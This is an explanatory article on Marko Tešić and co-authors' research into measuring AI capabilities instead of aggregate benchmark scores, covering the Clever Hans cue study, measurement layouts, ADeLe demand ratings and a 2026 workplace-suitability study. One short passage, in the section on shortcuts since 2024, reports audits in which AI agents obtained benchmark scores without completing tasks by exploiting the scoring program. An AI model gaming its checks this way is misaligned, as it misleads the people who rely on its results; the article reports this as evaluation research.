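# Marko Tešić on measuring AI capabilities rather than aggregate benchmark scores

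## Who is Marko Tešić, and what do his papers say is wrong with a single benchmark score?

Developers, buyers and regulators of artificial intelligence judge systems largely by their results on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. The public usually sees an aggregate score, which is one number that summarises results over many items, in most cases the share of correct answers. Marko Tešić, a psychologist and cognitive scientist who now works for the British government, has argued in several joint papers that this number carries too little information for the decisions people base on it. He and his co-authors want evaluators to estimate capabilities instead. A capability, in their sense, is a lasting property of a system, such as planning, that nobody observes directly but that helps explain which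 items the system passes.

Tešić has a BA in philosophy, an MA in logic and philosophy of science, and a PhD in psychology and cognitive science. As a Royal Academy of Engineering postdoctoral fellow, he studied how explanations of AI predictions change what people believe. He then became a research associate at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where, with support from the OECD, he worked on measuring the cognitive capabilities of AI systems and matching them to the requirements of human jobs. According to *Dr Marko Tešić*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), he is now a Senior AI Analyst at the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and works on AI's effects on productivity and the workforce. Two other Cambridge profiles, the Leverhulme Centre's *Marko Tesic* and CHIA's *Marko Tešić*, still list him as a research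 associate, but *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) gives DSIT as his affiliation.

Tešić has written nearly all his work on evaluation with others, so readers have to infer his own views from joint papers. His recurring co-authors are José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at Cambridge and Valencia, and Lucy Cheke, a Cambridge psychologist. Tešić also shared first authorship of *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), which surveys the field's rival schools and describes them as often working in isolation from one another.

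### What the number leaves out

Suppose a language model scores 85% on MMLU, a widely quoted set of college-level multiple-choice questions. Prunty and colleagues grant that the score gives some signal about the model's overall performance. But a user can learn little from it about why the model failed the remaining items, or how it will do on new questions that differ from those in the test. The score would be 85% whether the errors clustered in questions that need several steps of arithmetic or were scattered at random.

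Their analogy is the high jump. An athlete with a capability of two metres clears any bar at or below that height and reliably fails above it, so a coach who knows the figure can predict failure at three metres without a trial. A coach who knows that an athlete cleared 85% of attempts can't make that prediction without also knowing how high the bars were. Suppose two athletes each make 100 attempts, 85 of them at 1.50 m. The first can clear 2.00 m and makes the other 15 attempts at 2.10 m. The second can clear only 1.60 m and makes the other 15 at 1.70 m. Both clear 85% of their attempts, but only the first would clear a bar at 1.90 m.

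The height of the bar corresponds to a benchmark item's demand level, which is how much of a given capability the item requires. Benchmark builders rarely record demand levels and instead group items under headings such as "programming" or "question answering". A single item may also require several capabilities at once, which is one reason Prunty and colleagues call their own analogy simplistic.

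In some cases they even prefer the system with the lower score. If a system fails on tasks with identifiable demands, the organisation using it can keep it away from such tasks or hand them to a person. If the failures follow no pattern, the organisation must either check everything, which cancels much of the saved labour, or accept a risk it cannot describe. Intuition is a poor substitute for measurement here, because AI systems have what researchers call jagged profiles, far above any human in some respects and surprisingly weak in others. An employer can assume that any adult applicant has ordinary powers of perception and reasoning, but cannot assume the same of an AI system.

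The complaint about single scores is older than Tešić's papers. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, published in *Science* in 2023, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues objected to aggregate metrics and to outsiders' lack of access to the underlying results. The 16 authors included Cheke and Hernández-Orallo but not Tešić. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Study rethinking how we report AI research*, they recommended, among other things, that developers release a model's result on every item so that other researchers can run their own analyses. In VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*, Ryan Burnell gave the example of a chatbot that scores in the 90th percentile on the bar exam. That score is not enough to decide whether to use the chatbot in legal work, because the questions it got wrong may be the important ones or the ones that come up most. Melanie Mitchell, another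 of the authors, conceded that new publication habits will have a limited effect while companies do so much of the development.

### The Clever Hans study

Item-by-item results also let researchers check whether a correct answer came from the capability being tested. In a blog post for the Cambridge group, Kozzy Voudouris describes a test of whether language models can reason about other people's beliefs. In the story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and a character reads the label without looking inside. Several models correctly answered that the character would expect chocolate. But when the experimenter made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, the models still answered chocolate. The test is now several years old, but the problem is general. A correct answer can have many explanations, which lead to different predictions about how the model will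 answer the next question.

Psychologists call one version of this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to small involuntary movements of its questioner. *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, October 2024) looks for this effect in language-model benchmarks. Tešić and Lorenzo Pacchiardi contributed equally to the paper. It concerns internal validity, the degree to which a test result is due to what the designers want to measure and not to some other cue or flaw.

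Researchers had already found single-word cues in older benchmarks. On one test of argument comprehension, BERT, an early language model, could get items right by relying on the word "not". The new question was whether combinations of such cues would reveal the answers in benchmarks for modern large language models.

Tešić and his co-authors trained classifiers to predict the correct answers on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, each of which uses the same answer options for every item, such as "true" and "false". The subjects included causal and legal reasoning, moral judgement, metaphor and spatial inference. For each benchmark they used logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, which gives each feature of a text a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum to a probability for each option. The features were also simple. Twelve of the thirteen feature sets recorded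 which single words, or which single words and adjacent pairs, occur in the question, with small variations such as counting whole words or word fragments. The thirteenth held measures of readability and vocabulary, such as the Flesch Reading Ease score. They chose the best settings on one part of the data and tested the classifier on another part that it had not been trained on.

This kind of classifier cannot follow a story or a legal argument. If it still predicts the right answers, the questions contain cues that make the capability unnecessary.

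Plain accuracy would mislead as a yardstick, since the benchmarks offer between two and seven options and guessing pays better with two. The authors therefore used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of items the classifier gets right and $P_e$ is the share that random guessing would get right. Kappa is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing. If guessing succeeds half the time, a classifier with 60% accuracy has a kappa of (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, and one with 80% accuracy has 0.6. A convention from the 1970s treats agreement as detectable from about 0.2 and considerable above 0.6.

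On a well-controlled benchmark, kappa should be close to zero. It exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks, most of which showed fair to moderate agreement. Corporate Lobbying, which belongs to the LegalBench collection of legal tests, and SpaceNLI, a test of inferences about space, had values consistently above 0.6. Kappa was near zero or negative on some of the other benchmarks, so the flaw is not universal. Language models' scores had a similar spread whether the classifiers did well or badly on a benchmark, so the predictable benchmarks were not simply the easy ones.

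A shortcut can exist without language models using it, so the authors tested whether they did. This required item-by-item results, which Burnell and colleagues had asked developers to release. The authors collected these results for 44 models from 11 families, using public records for the legal benchmarks and two others and running the models themselves for the rest. They kept only the benchmarks where kappa was at least 0.2, and split each benchmark's test items into those the classifier had got right and those it had got wrong. If models were using the same word cues as the classifier, they should do better on the first group. For each family, the authors ran a one-sided paired t-test, which estimates how easily chance alone could produce a gap this large, and corrected the p-values to account for testing 11 families at once.

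Models from Meta, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Writer did better on the predictable items, with corrected p-values between 0.059 and 0.089. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this evidence moderate and the advantage small. The evidence was weaker for Anthropic (0.16) and Aleph Alpha (0.20), and there was little or none for the other five families, including Google's. No family's corrected p-value was below the usual threshold of 0.05.

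They say this is inconclusive. The predictable items may also be easier, in which case a model with the real capability would do better on them too. They doubt this explanation because only some families show the pattern. That reply is weaker than it looks because, by their own account, many of the families had too little data to show it (two models and five benchmarks, compared with 18 models and at least a dozen benchmarks for OpenAI). Researchers could settle the question by changing the cue words, leaving the problem itself intact, and seeing whether the answers change, as others have done with older benchmarks. Even if a model turned out not to rely on word pairs, it might still be using some other surface cue that nobody has looked for.

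Researchers who study animals routinely take precautions against all this. They wear opaque goggles or play recorded commands to avoid giving the answer away, and they vary and counterbalance the stimuli. AI evaluators had no such habit, and getting them to adopt it is a large part of what the Cambridge group wants. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) argues that the prevailing methods are fundamentally inadequate and that the field should learn from the cognitive sciences, which have long assessed intelligence across species.

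### Shortcuts and contamination since 2024

The newest models in the Clever Hans study date from January 2024, so its findings about particular companies are out of date. Its finding about the benchmarks is less dated, because a question that gives away its answer does so for any model.

Later reviews found more problems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) lists many faults, including contamination (test items that appear in a model's training data), doubtful links between a test and the ability it is named for, and gaming of the results. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* describes a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Many relied on unclear definitions, and only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons. Without such a test, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead is real or just noise.

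Contamination, like a word cue, produces correct answers that are poor evidence of capability. A milder form occurs without leaked test items, when developers train their models, to different degrees, on the kind of task in the test. Sanmi Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, cites 2025 work on this practice by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt. Although this is not cheating, it distorts comparisons between model families.

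The shortcuts have changed as the systems have. Many newer benchmarks give an AI agent a task and use a program to check the outcome. Koyejo points to 2026 audits in which agents could get the score without completing the task, and in which unintentional bugs in the tasks were enough to change the rankings. Getting the score this way is a Clever Hans effect in which the agent exploits the scoring program instead of a questioner's cues, and a search for telltale word pairs would not detect it.

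Many older tests have become too easy. A 2026 study by Mubashara Akhtar and colleagues, which Koyejo also cites, found that nearly half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) names GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as the prime example. When every leading system scores near the top, the aggregate score is no longer useful even for comparing them, which was its best use.

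### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are useful because they give every system the same items, mark the answers by a rule that does not depend on who built the system, and let researchers repeat the test on next year's model. Demonstrations and expert impressions offer none of this. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran its first benchmark for turning speech into text in 1987. The most advanced AI systems of the day could not beat supposedly dumb statistical methods, which would have been easy to overlook without a common test.

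Hardt, the person in Quanta's headline, has written a book on benchmarks and considers them fundamentally broken but not beyond repair. He accepts most of the standard criticisms but defends benchmarks, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, for how they rank models. In image recognition, accuracy figures did not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the order of the models largely did. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, making it as different as they could from the standard benchmark, ImageNet, except in size. When they trained the main model designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Koyejo reports a similar result from 2019, when accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on a new ImageNet test set but the order of the models held almost perfectly.

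Hardt does not think language models have inherited this stability. Their developers train them on much of the internet, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. He proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. When a score combines many tasks, adding a weak model to the list can change the order at the top, a problem familiar from voting theory. Competent graders also become scarce once models surpass the people who grade them. Using other models as judges is of limited help because they are biased in their own favour, and at the frontier even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of reliably graded answers.

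Koyejo's essay explains why critics and defenders of benchmarks are so often arguing about different questions. A developer who wants to know whether a change has improved a model needs only the direction in which the score moved, and a wrong reading wastes a training cycle. Somebody who must decide whether a system is fit for use needs the score to show what the system can do, and mistakes there usually harm people who had no part in the measurement. In high-jump terms, a ranking may show which athlete is better without showing whether either can clear three metres. Tešić and his co-authors write mostly about decisions on fitness for use, so Hardt's evidence on rankings does little to answer them. But their evidence on shortcuts is a problem for Hardt's case wherever some models exploit a cue more than others.

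Their alternative still depends on benchmarks. Prunty and colleagues build their tests from existing benchmark items, each rated for its demands, and the measurement layout, a statistical model from the same group, also infers capabilities from passes and failures. Shortcuts in the items would therefore distort the estimates. For example, a system that picks the right option on a demanding item because of a word in the question would get credit for a capability it may not have.

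## How can capabilities be inferred from a record of passes and failures?

Suppose an AI agent is moving through a simulated arena when a reward disappears behind one of three walls. To collect it, the agent must understand that the reward still exists (psychologists call this object permanence), remember which wall it went behind, and find its way there over ramps. A single failure does not show which of these abilities the agent lacks. But if the agent does well on other tasks that need memory or complicated navigation, and fails mainly when the reward is out of sight, it probably lacks object permanence and will probably fail new tasks that depend heavily on it.

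Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) call this kind of inference triangulation in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. Successes need the same scrutiny as failures. An agent without object permanence may reach the reward because it learned in training to go forward and turn left, and an agent with object permanence may run out of time because it took a roundabout route. Testers therefore need control items, such as the same arena with transparent walls.

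Nobody can do this reasoning by hand for several capabilities and thousands of items. Burden and five co-authors, including Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, built the measurement layout to do it. Tešić was not one of them, but he co-wrote the August 2026 study that applies a version of the layout to language models.

### Why ordinary test theory suits AI badly

Psychologists already have methods for inferring abilities from test results. Factor analysis takes many people's scores on many tests and looks for a few hidden variables that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. Item response theory works with single items. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b$, and makes the chance of success depend on the difference between them:

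$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Researchers estimate the abilities and the difficulties together, from one table of results.

Both methods need a population of test-takers, preferably a stable one. Factor analysis can only detect a capability on which the test-takers differ, because a capability that every model of a generation has, or that none has, explains none of the variation in scores. The ADeLe Team, a group that includes Hernández-Orallo, points out in a 2026 explainer that one study of language models found three underlying factors, another found one and a third found two. The team attributes the disagreement mainly to the changing mix of models and the narrow choice of benchmarks. Hernández-Orallo co-authored the three-factor study.

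Item response theory has a similar weakness, because it infers an item's difficulty from who passes it. Burden and colleagues object that the estimates for old systems and items can therefore change whenever new ones are added. The ADeLe Team raises the same objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies item response theory to a large collection of models and benchmarks and gives each model a single number. Ordinary item response theory also cannot predict how a system will do on a new item, because it has no difficulty estimate until someone has taken the item. An older variant, the linear logistic test model, avoids this problem by calculating difficulty from an item's demands, but it still needs results from a population of test-takers and gives each of them only one ability.

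Psychologists pool results from many people because one person may answer only 50 items, so a single odd item can distort that person's result. A language model can answer 16,000 items, which makes it feasible to estimate many capabilities from one system's results alone.

### How a measurement layout works

A measurement layout is a diagram of what success on an item requires, with an equation for every arrow. It includes the item's known features, such as how far away the reward is, and the system's unknown properties: its capabilities, its biases (such as a habit of turning right) and a noise level for erratic behaviour. The equations combine these features and properties into a chance of success. If a task needs two capabilities at once, the layout multiplies the chances, and if one capability can stand in for the other, it adds them.

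The layout predicts results from capabilities, and the researchers use Bayes' rule to work backwards from results to capabilities. They start with a wide range of possible values for each capability and give more weight to values that make the observed passes and failures probable. The result is an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for each capability.

The first test used the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which entrants trained agents for tasks adapted from research on animals and children. Burden and colleagues used the results of 68 agents on 69 simple tasks that involved finding and reaching a reward. Their model included two capabilities, navigation and vision, plus a left-right bias and noise. The chance of navigating successfully was a logistic function of navigation ability minus the distance to the reward, and a reward behind the agent was treated as 1.5 times as far away.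 Navigation ability is therefore measured in the same unit as distance and does not depend on how the other 67 agents did.

Agents with similar scores had very different profiles. ocorcoll-AI passed 39% of the tasks and cocel passed 36%. On navigation, where the scale runs to 5.3, the estimates were 1.65 for ocorcoll-AI and 0.25 for cocel. On vision, where it runs to 1.9, they were 0.31 and 1.07. With only 69 tasks, the uncertainty was large; the standard deviation of ocorcoll-AI's navigation estimate was 0.90. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of tasks, the layout predicted results on a held-back fifth of the tasks better than the average success rate did. There was little variation to explain in the results of agents that passed or failed nearly everything.

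Nobody knew the true abilities of the competition agents, so the researchers split into two teams for a harder test. Team A simulated 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses on 2,188 items from an object-permanence battery based on experiments with primates and day-old chicks. Team B, which had not seen the descriptions of these agents, built a layout with seven capabilities and tried to recover the agents' strengths and weaknesses.

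Team B described about three-quarters of the agents correctly. It did best on those that had object permanence but one specific weakness, such as lava or ramps. It missed both of the "fraudsters", agents that went to where they had last seen the reward. That rule works on nearly everything in the battery except the chick tasks, where it leads the agent into lava. Only 36 of the 2,188 items were chick tasks that tested object permanence. The statistics did not solve this Clever Hans problem, because an evaluator can catch such an agent only with enough items on which the shortcut fails.

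Other mistakes came from features that Team B had left out of the layout. One simulated agent usually failed when the object hiding the reward was bright green. The layout did not include colour, and Team B concluded that the agent had a slight problem with lava. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in the object-permanence estimates was 0.28 across all 30 agents, but 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout. Researchers can use a layout to attribute a failure only to causes that its designers thought of, which is why Burden and colleagues say the main obstacle to using layouts is the need for detailed knowledge of each domain.

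### The version in the August 2026 study

Prunty and colleagues replaced the hand-built diagram with a general formula. Each item has a demand level $D$ from 0 to 5 on each capability, and each system has a level $c$ on the same capability. Both are on a logarithmic scale, so one more level of demand multiplies the difficulty by a constant, about 2.7. With the slope set to 1, the system's margin on a capability is

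$$m = c - D$$

A positive margin means that the system has more of the capability than the item requires. Capabilities that the item does not require drop out. The formula then combines the remaining $K$ margins into one number, $z$, and converts it to a chance of success:

$$z = \alpha - \frac{1}{\tau}\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} e^{-\tau m_k}\right), \qquad P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

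The part after $\alpha$ is a soft minimum of the margins, and $\tau$ sets how much the lowest one dominates. When $\tau$ is near zero, the formula averages the margins, so a strength can make up for a weakness. At very high values, only the lowest margin counts. The study uses $\tau = 1$.

If a system has planning 2 and language 4, and $\alpha$ is 0, an item that demands planning 1 and language 2 leaves margins of 1 and 2. The mean of $e^{-1}$ and $e^{-2}$ is about 0.25, so $z$ is 1.38 and the chance of success is about 0.80. If the item demands planning 3 instead, the margins are −1 and 2, and the chance falls to about 0.41. Averaging these margins directly would give 0.5 and a chance of about 0.62.

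The gap grows if the system improves at language alone. With language at 10 instead of 4, averaging would put its chance of passing the harder item at 0.97. The soft minimum gives 0.42, and further gains in language would barely raise it.

At $\tau = 1$, though, a system can still pass an item when one of its capabilities falls short. This system would have a predicted chance of just 0.27 on an item that demanded only planning, at level 3. Adding an easy language demand raises that chance, because the formula takes a mean over all the capabilities an item requires. If an item has eight demands and a system easily meets seven, its predicted chance is almost 0.75 even with a planning margin of −1. Prunty and colleagues leave to future work whether real tasks behave this way.

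The same numbers can be used to infer capabilities from results. Suppose that a system's language level is known to be 4 and its planning level is equally likely to be 1 or 3. It fails an item that demands planning 2 and language 2. A system with planning 3 would fail such an item about 20% of the time, and one with planning 1 about 59% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the planning level is 1 rises from 0.50 to about 0.75, and a second such failure would raise it to about 0.90. The real model does this for every capability at once, over a continuous range of values and thousands of items.

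When $\alpha$ is 0, a system facing a single demand equal to its own level $c$ has an even chance of passing. It is therefore too generous to read $c$ as the level up to which the system passes, like the height in the high-jump example. When $\alpha$ is not 0, $c$ no longer marks even the point where the odds are equal. If $\alpha$ is −2, the chance of passing at $c$ is about 0.12, and the system reaches even odds only on items two levels lower.

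One system's results also can't determine $\alpha$. A system with planning 3, language 5 and an $\alpha$ of −1 would have the same chance of passing each item as the system in the example. The results show that its language is two levels above its planning, but not how high either is. Prunty and colleagues therefore estimate a single $\alpha$ for all the systems they profile. This makes the systems comparable, but it gives up some of the independence that made measurement layouts attractive, since adding a system to the group can shift every system's estimated overall level.

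### ADeLe and the rating of demands

The formula needs a demand level for every capability on every item, and paying experts for hundreds of thousands of ratings would be very expensive. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a language model could do the rating. The paper, published in *Nature* in 2026, has 26 authors, including Prunty, Burden, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, but again not Tešić.

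Their test battery, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), has written rubrics for 18 dimensions. Eleven are broad abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely it is that the item, or something like it, has appeared before) and volume (how long the item would take a competent person). They are included to separate real difficulty from other things that affect scores. For example, ten easy sums marked as a single item are harder to get completely right than one, but they need no more mathematical ability. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess.

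Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5 and above, with three sample items per level. A classic test of false belief, in which a child looks for a marble where she left it although someone has since moved it, may be at level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The levels are meant to be absolute. According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper by Zhou and colleagues, a level 3 item is one that at least one person in a group of about a thousand would almost certainly get right.

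OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the 18 rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. The ratings alone revealed flaws in the benchmarks. For example, a civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other dimensions, so a low score could have many causes.

The authors then ran 15 language models on the battery. They defined a model's ability on a dimension as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items on which no other demand was higher. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and passed 62% of the relevant items. Filling the test with copies of the hardest items would lower its score to below 40% but leave its estimated ability at 4.3. This method takes one dimension at a time and is simpler than a measurement layout. Prunty and colleagues combined the rubric method with the layout.

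### How well demand ratings predict success

If the ratings capture what makes items hard, they should predict which ones a model will pass. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, to predict passes using only the 19 numbers for each item. They compared it with a random forest that used word embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a question's words, and with a Llama model fine-tuned on the full text of the questions.

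The measure was AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item that the model passed than to one that it failed. Guessing gives 0.5, as does predicting the model's average score for every item. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint and are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
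|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Items from tasks not used in training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Items from benchmarks not used in training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The fine-tuned model did as well as the ratings on familiar tasks, but the ratings did better on unfamiliar ones. The ratings also gave more accurate probabilities. On new benchmarks, their predicted success rates differed from the actual rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the other two.

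Predictions were worse for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. The authors attribute this to a shortage of very hard items and gaps in the range of demands that the battery covers. Today's leading systems are reasoning models far stronger than o1, so the shortage must be worse now. The ADeLe Team has called for new versions of the battery.

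These results are better evidence for the demand ratings than for the ability profiles, because the predictor learns directly from ratings and outcomes and never uses a profile. The supplement reports that atypicality, volume and guessability predict success fairly well on their own, though none of them is a cognitive capability. A predictor with only six of the 19 dimensions lost just 0.01 to 0.03 on average. The ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of dimensions matters little, as long as researchers test how well the dimensions predict. Forecasting therefore doesn't depend much on that choice, but for the same reason good predictions cannot show that these 18 dimensions are the right way to divide up what a system can do.

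### Is it circular to let a language model rate the items?

A language model rates the difficulty of tests that language models then take. If the models share a blind spot, the rater may overlook the demand that makes the others fail. GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

Prunty and colleagues raise this objection and say that the separation of roles partly answers it, because the rater only has to apply a rubric in which human experts have defined each level, not solve the item. Earlier research has found that language models agree well with people on this kind of work. Zhou and colleagues checked this for their own rubrics. Five people rated a sample of items and reached a consensus, and GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

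The predictions are a further check on the ratings, since passes and failures do not depend on the rater's opinion, and ratings unrelated to real difficulty would not have predicted them. GPT-4o, which rated the tasks, was the easiest of the 15 models to predict on familiar tasks. This need not be a sign of circularity, because it was also the easiest for the two methods that did not use its ratings.

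Neither reply fully answers the concern that the dimensions may be misnamed. A rating labelled "logical reasoning" could predict failure because it tracks the length or obscurity of the question, and a profile built on it would then give the wrong reason for the failure. The best evidence against this is that the ratings agree with those of human raters, but that evidence comes from five people and a sample of the items.

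## What did the 2026 study find about AI systems and workplace tasks?

Tešić did OECD-backed research on AI and job requirements to understand shifts in the labour market, according to CSaP. In 2025 the OECD published its own AI Capability Indicators. It thanks Tešić and Cheke among the experts who reviewed or advised on the indicators.

In May 2026 Tešić, Prunty, Cheke, Hernández-Orallo and nine others released *Reverse Turing tests for human-machine task suitability assessments should be profile-driven*. Prunty and colleagues cite it for the idea that comparing a detailed capability profile with a task's demands can predict where a person or a machine will succeed. In their own study, published in August 2026 with support from the consulting firm Accenture, they applied this idea to six AI models. They estimated each model's capabilities, asked workers which capabilities their jobs need,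 and combined the two into a score for how well each model suits each of 18 work activities.

### From 22 benchmarks to eight capabilities

The authors began with 18 capabilities from psychology and cognitive science, such as working memory, planning and object permanence. They wrote a rubric for each, modeled on ADeLe. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash separately rated items from 22 existing benchmarks, which gave a battery of 19,535 items with valid ratings. The items include medical questions, planning puzzles and stories about which characters know what.

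The two raters barely agreed on attention or prospective memory (remembering to do what one had planned). Their rank correlations were 0.09 and −0.03, and the authors dropped both capabilities. For the other 16, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. The authors also report that the raters were within one level of each other on at least 74% of items for each of those 16. This is weak reassurance, because the figures for the two dropped capabilities were 79% and 82%. If most ratings fall in a narrow band, two raters will usually be close even if they disagree about which items are harder. Both raters were language models, and the authors report no check of these new rubrics against human ratings.

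Items that are hard in one respect tend to be hard in others, so the authors merged capabilities whose demands rose and fell together. Eight remained. Language, object permanence, semantic memory (for facts) and episodic memory (for events) stayed as they were. The other four are groups:

- social cognition, which covers other people's beliefs and emotions
- instrumental reasoning, about causes and the uses of objects
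- information integration and control, which includes working memory and metacognition
- action planning and simulation, which covers planning, procedural memory (for practised skills), mental simulation and spatial navigation

A model gets one level for each group, so the profile cannot show that it plans well but navigates badly.

The battery is also fairly easy. No item reaches level 5 on any of the eight capabilities, and at most 7% of the items that require a given capability are at level 4. For language, 97% are at level 1 or 2. One of the benchmarks, Fantasy Reasoning, was also in the Clever Hans study, but its 201 items are about 1% of the battery, so word cues in them could distort the results only slightly. The authors report no search for such cues in the other 21 benchmarks.

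### A test on invented agents

Like Burden and colleagues, the authors first tested their method on simulated agents, 20 in all, whose true profiles they knew. They recovered the shape of the profiles well. The correlation between true and estimated strengths and weaknesses, each taken relative to the agent's own average, was 0.92. How well they recovered the overall level depended on whether the agents shared an intercept, $\alpha$, in the success formula. The correlation between true and estimated levels was 0.98 with one intercept for all the agents, but only 0.12 with a separate intercept for each.

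The last figure is less impressive than it looks because the simulated agents shared an intercept, and real models may not. If a real model often loses marks for badly formatted answers, for example, a shared intercept will make it look less capable than it is.

The 2026 study also used simulations to choose $\tau$, which sets how much the weakest capability dominates. It tested five values, each time using the same value to simulate the results and to interpret them. It chose 1 because that value gave the highest correlation (0.76) for the worst-recovered capability, not because of evidence from real tasks.

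The simulated agents also covered a narrower range than the real models. Their levels ran from 1.08 to 4.60, while the estimates for real models run from −0.51 to 6.34, and 18 of those 48 estimates are outside the simulated range.

With 19,535 results for each model, the researchers could have run a better test by estimating the profiles from some of the results and predicting the rest, as Burden and colleagues did with a fifth of their tasks. Neither the main text nor the appendices report such a prediction. This is the study's most serious gap, because the main argument for measuring capabilities is that they predict results on new tasks.

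### The profiles of six models

The table gives the share of items each model passed, its mean level across all eight capabilities, and its level on five of them.

| Model | Items passed | Mean level | Semantic memory | Language | Planning and simulation | Episodic memory | Object permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 3.70 | 6.25 | 5.03 | 4.25 | 2.67 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 3.38 | 6.12 | 4.96 | 2.37 | 2.93 | 0.11 |
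| o4-mini | 62% | 2.88 | 6.34 | 2.90 | 1.63 | 3.23 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49% | 2.79 | 5.73 | 4.93 | 0.03 | 2.98 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 nano | 56% | 2.75 | 6.17 | 2.22 | 1.34 | 4.51 | −0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 2.58 | 2.95 | 4.07 | 2.31 | 3.06 | 1.58 |

On average, the models were strongest in semantic memory, social cognition and language, and weakest in planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence. The two Gemini 3 models' advantage was in information integration and control, where they scored about 5 and the others scored between 2.2 and 4.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also far ahead in planning. Both had only slightly more knowledge than most of the other models.

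Prunty and colleagues overstate the similarity between the shapes of the six profiles when they call it remarkable, since the published levels for GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash have a correlation of only about 0.42. Some of the similarity may also come from the rubrics. The researchers do not assume that level 4 on one capability equals level 4 on another. If level 1 for object permanence is as hard as level 3 for semantic memory, every model will look bad at object permanence. Comparing models on a single capability avoids this problem. The highest estimates are also extrapolations, because a level of 6 is well above anything in the battery.

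### What workers said their jobs require

For the other half of the study, the authors surveyed 539 people and kept 410 responses after quality checks, 85 from partner companies and 325 from the online platform Prolific. Each respondent picked the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as researching, coding and building rapport. They then learned what the 18 capabilities mean and took a quiz on them. For each activity they had picked, they designed an imaginary robot helper by choosing the five capabilities it would need most and dividing 100 points among them.

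The answers varied little across activities. Planning, semantic memory, working memory, language and procedural memory received the most points in almost every activity. Social cognition received more weight in social activities, and pattern recognition received more in analytical ones.

To combine these answers with the profiles, the authors turned the points for each activity into weights, $w_k$, that add up to 1, and took a weighted geometric mean of the model's capabilities. On the logarithmic scale of the levels, $c_k$, this is an ordinary weighted average:

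$$\log S = \sum_k w_k c_k$$

If an activity needed only planning and language, in equal measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score (4.25 + 5.03)/2 = 4.64 and GPT-4o mini would score (0.03 + 4.93)/2 = 2.48. The two models have almost equal language scores, so planning accounts for nearly all of the gap.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities, with scores of about 4.1 to 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash was second, and the other four models had overlapping scores between 1.7 and 3.4. Averaged over the six models, scores were highest for admin (3.47) and researching (3.31) and lowest for tool use (2.43) and long-term planning (2.50). Problem solving and decision making, which workers rated the most important activities, scored only 2.72 each.

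The type of mean, which sets how far a model's strengths can make up for its weaknesses, hardly affects which model comes first. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost first place only on admin, and only at the most extreme setting. The order of the other models is much less certain. On a typical activity, only six of the 15 pairs of models had scores whose 95% intervals did not overlap.

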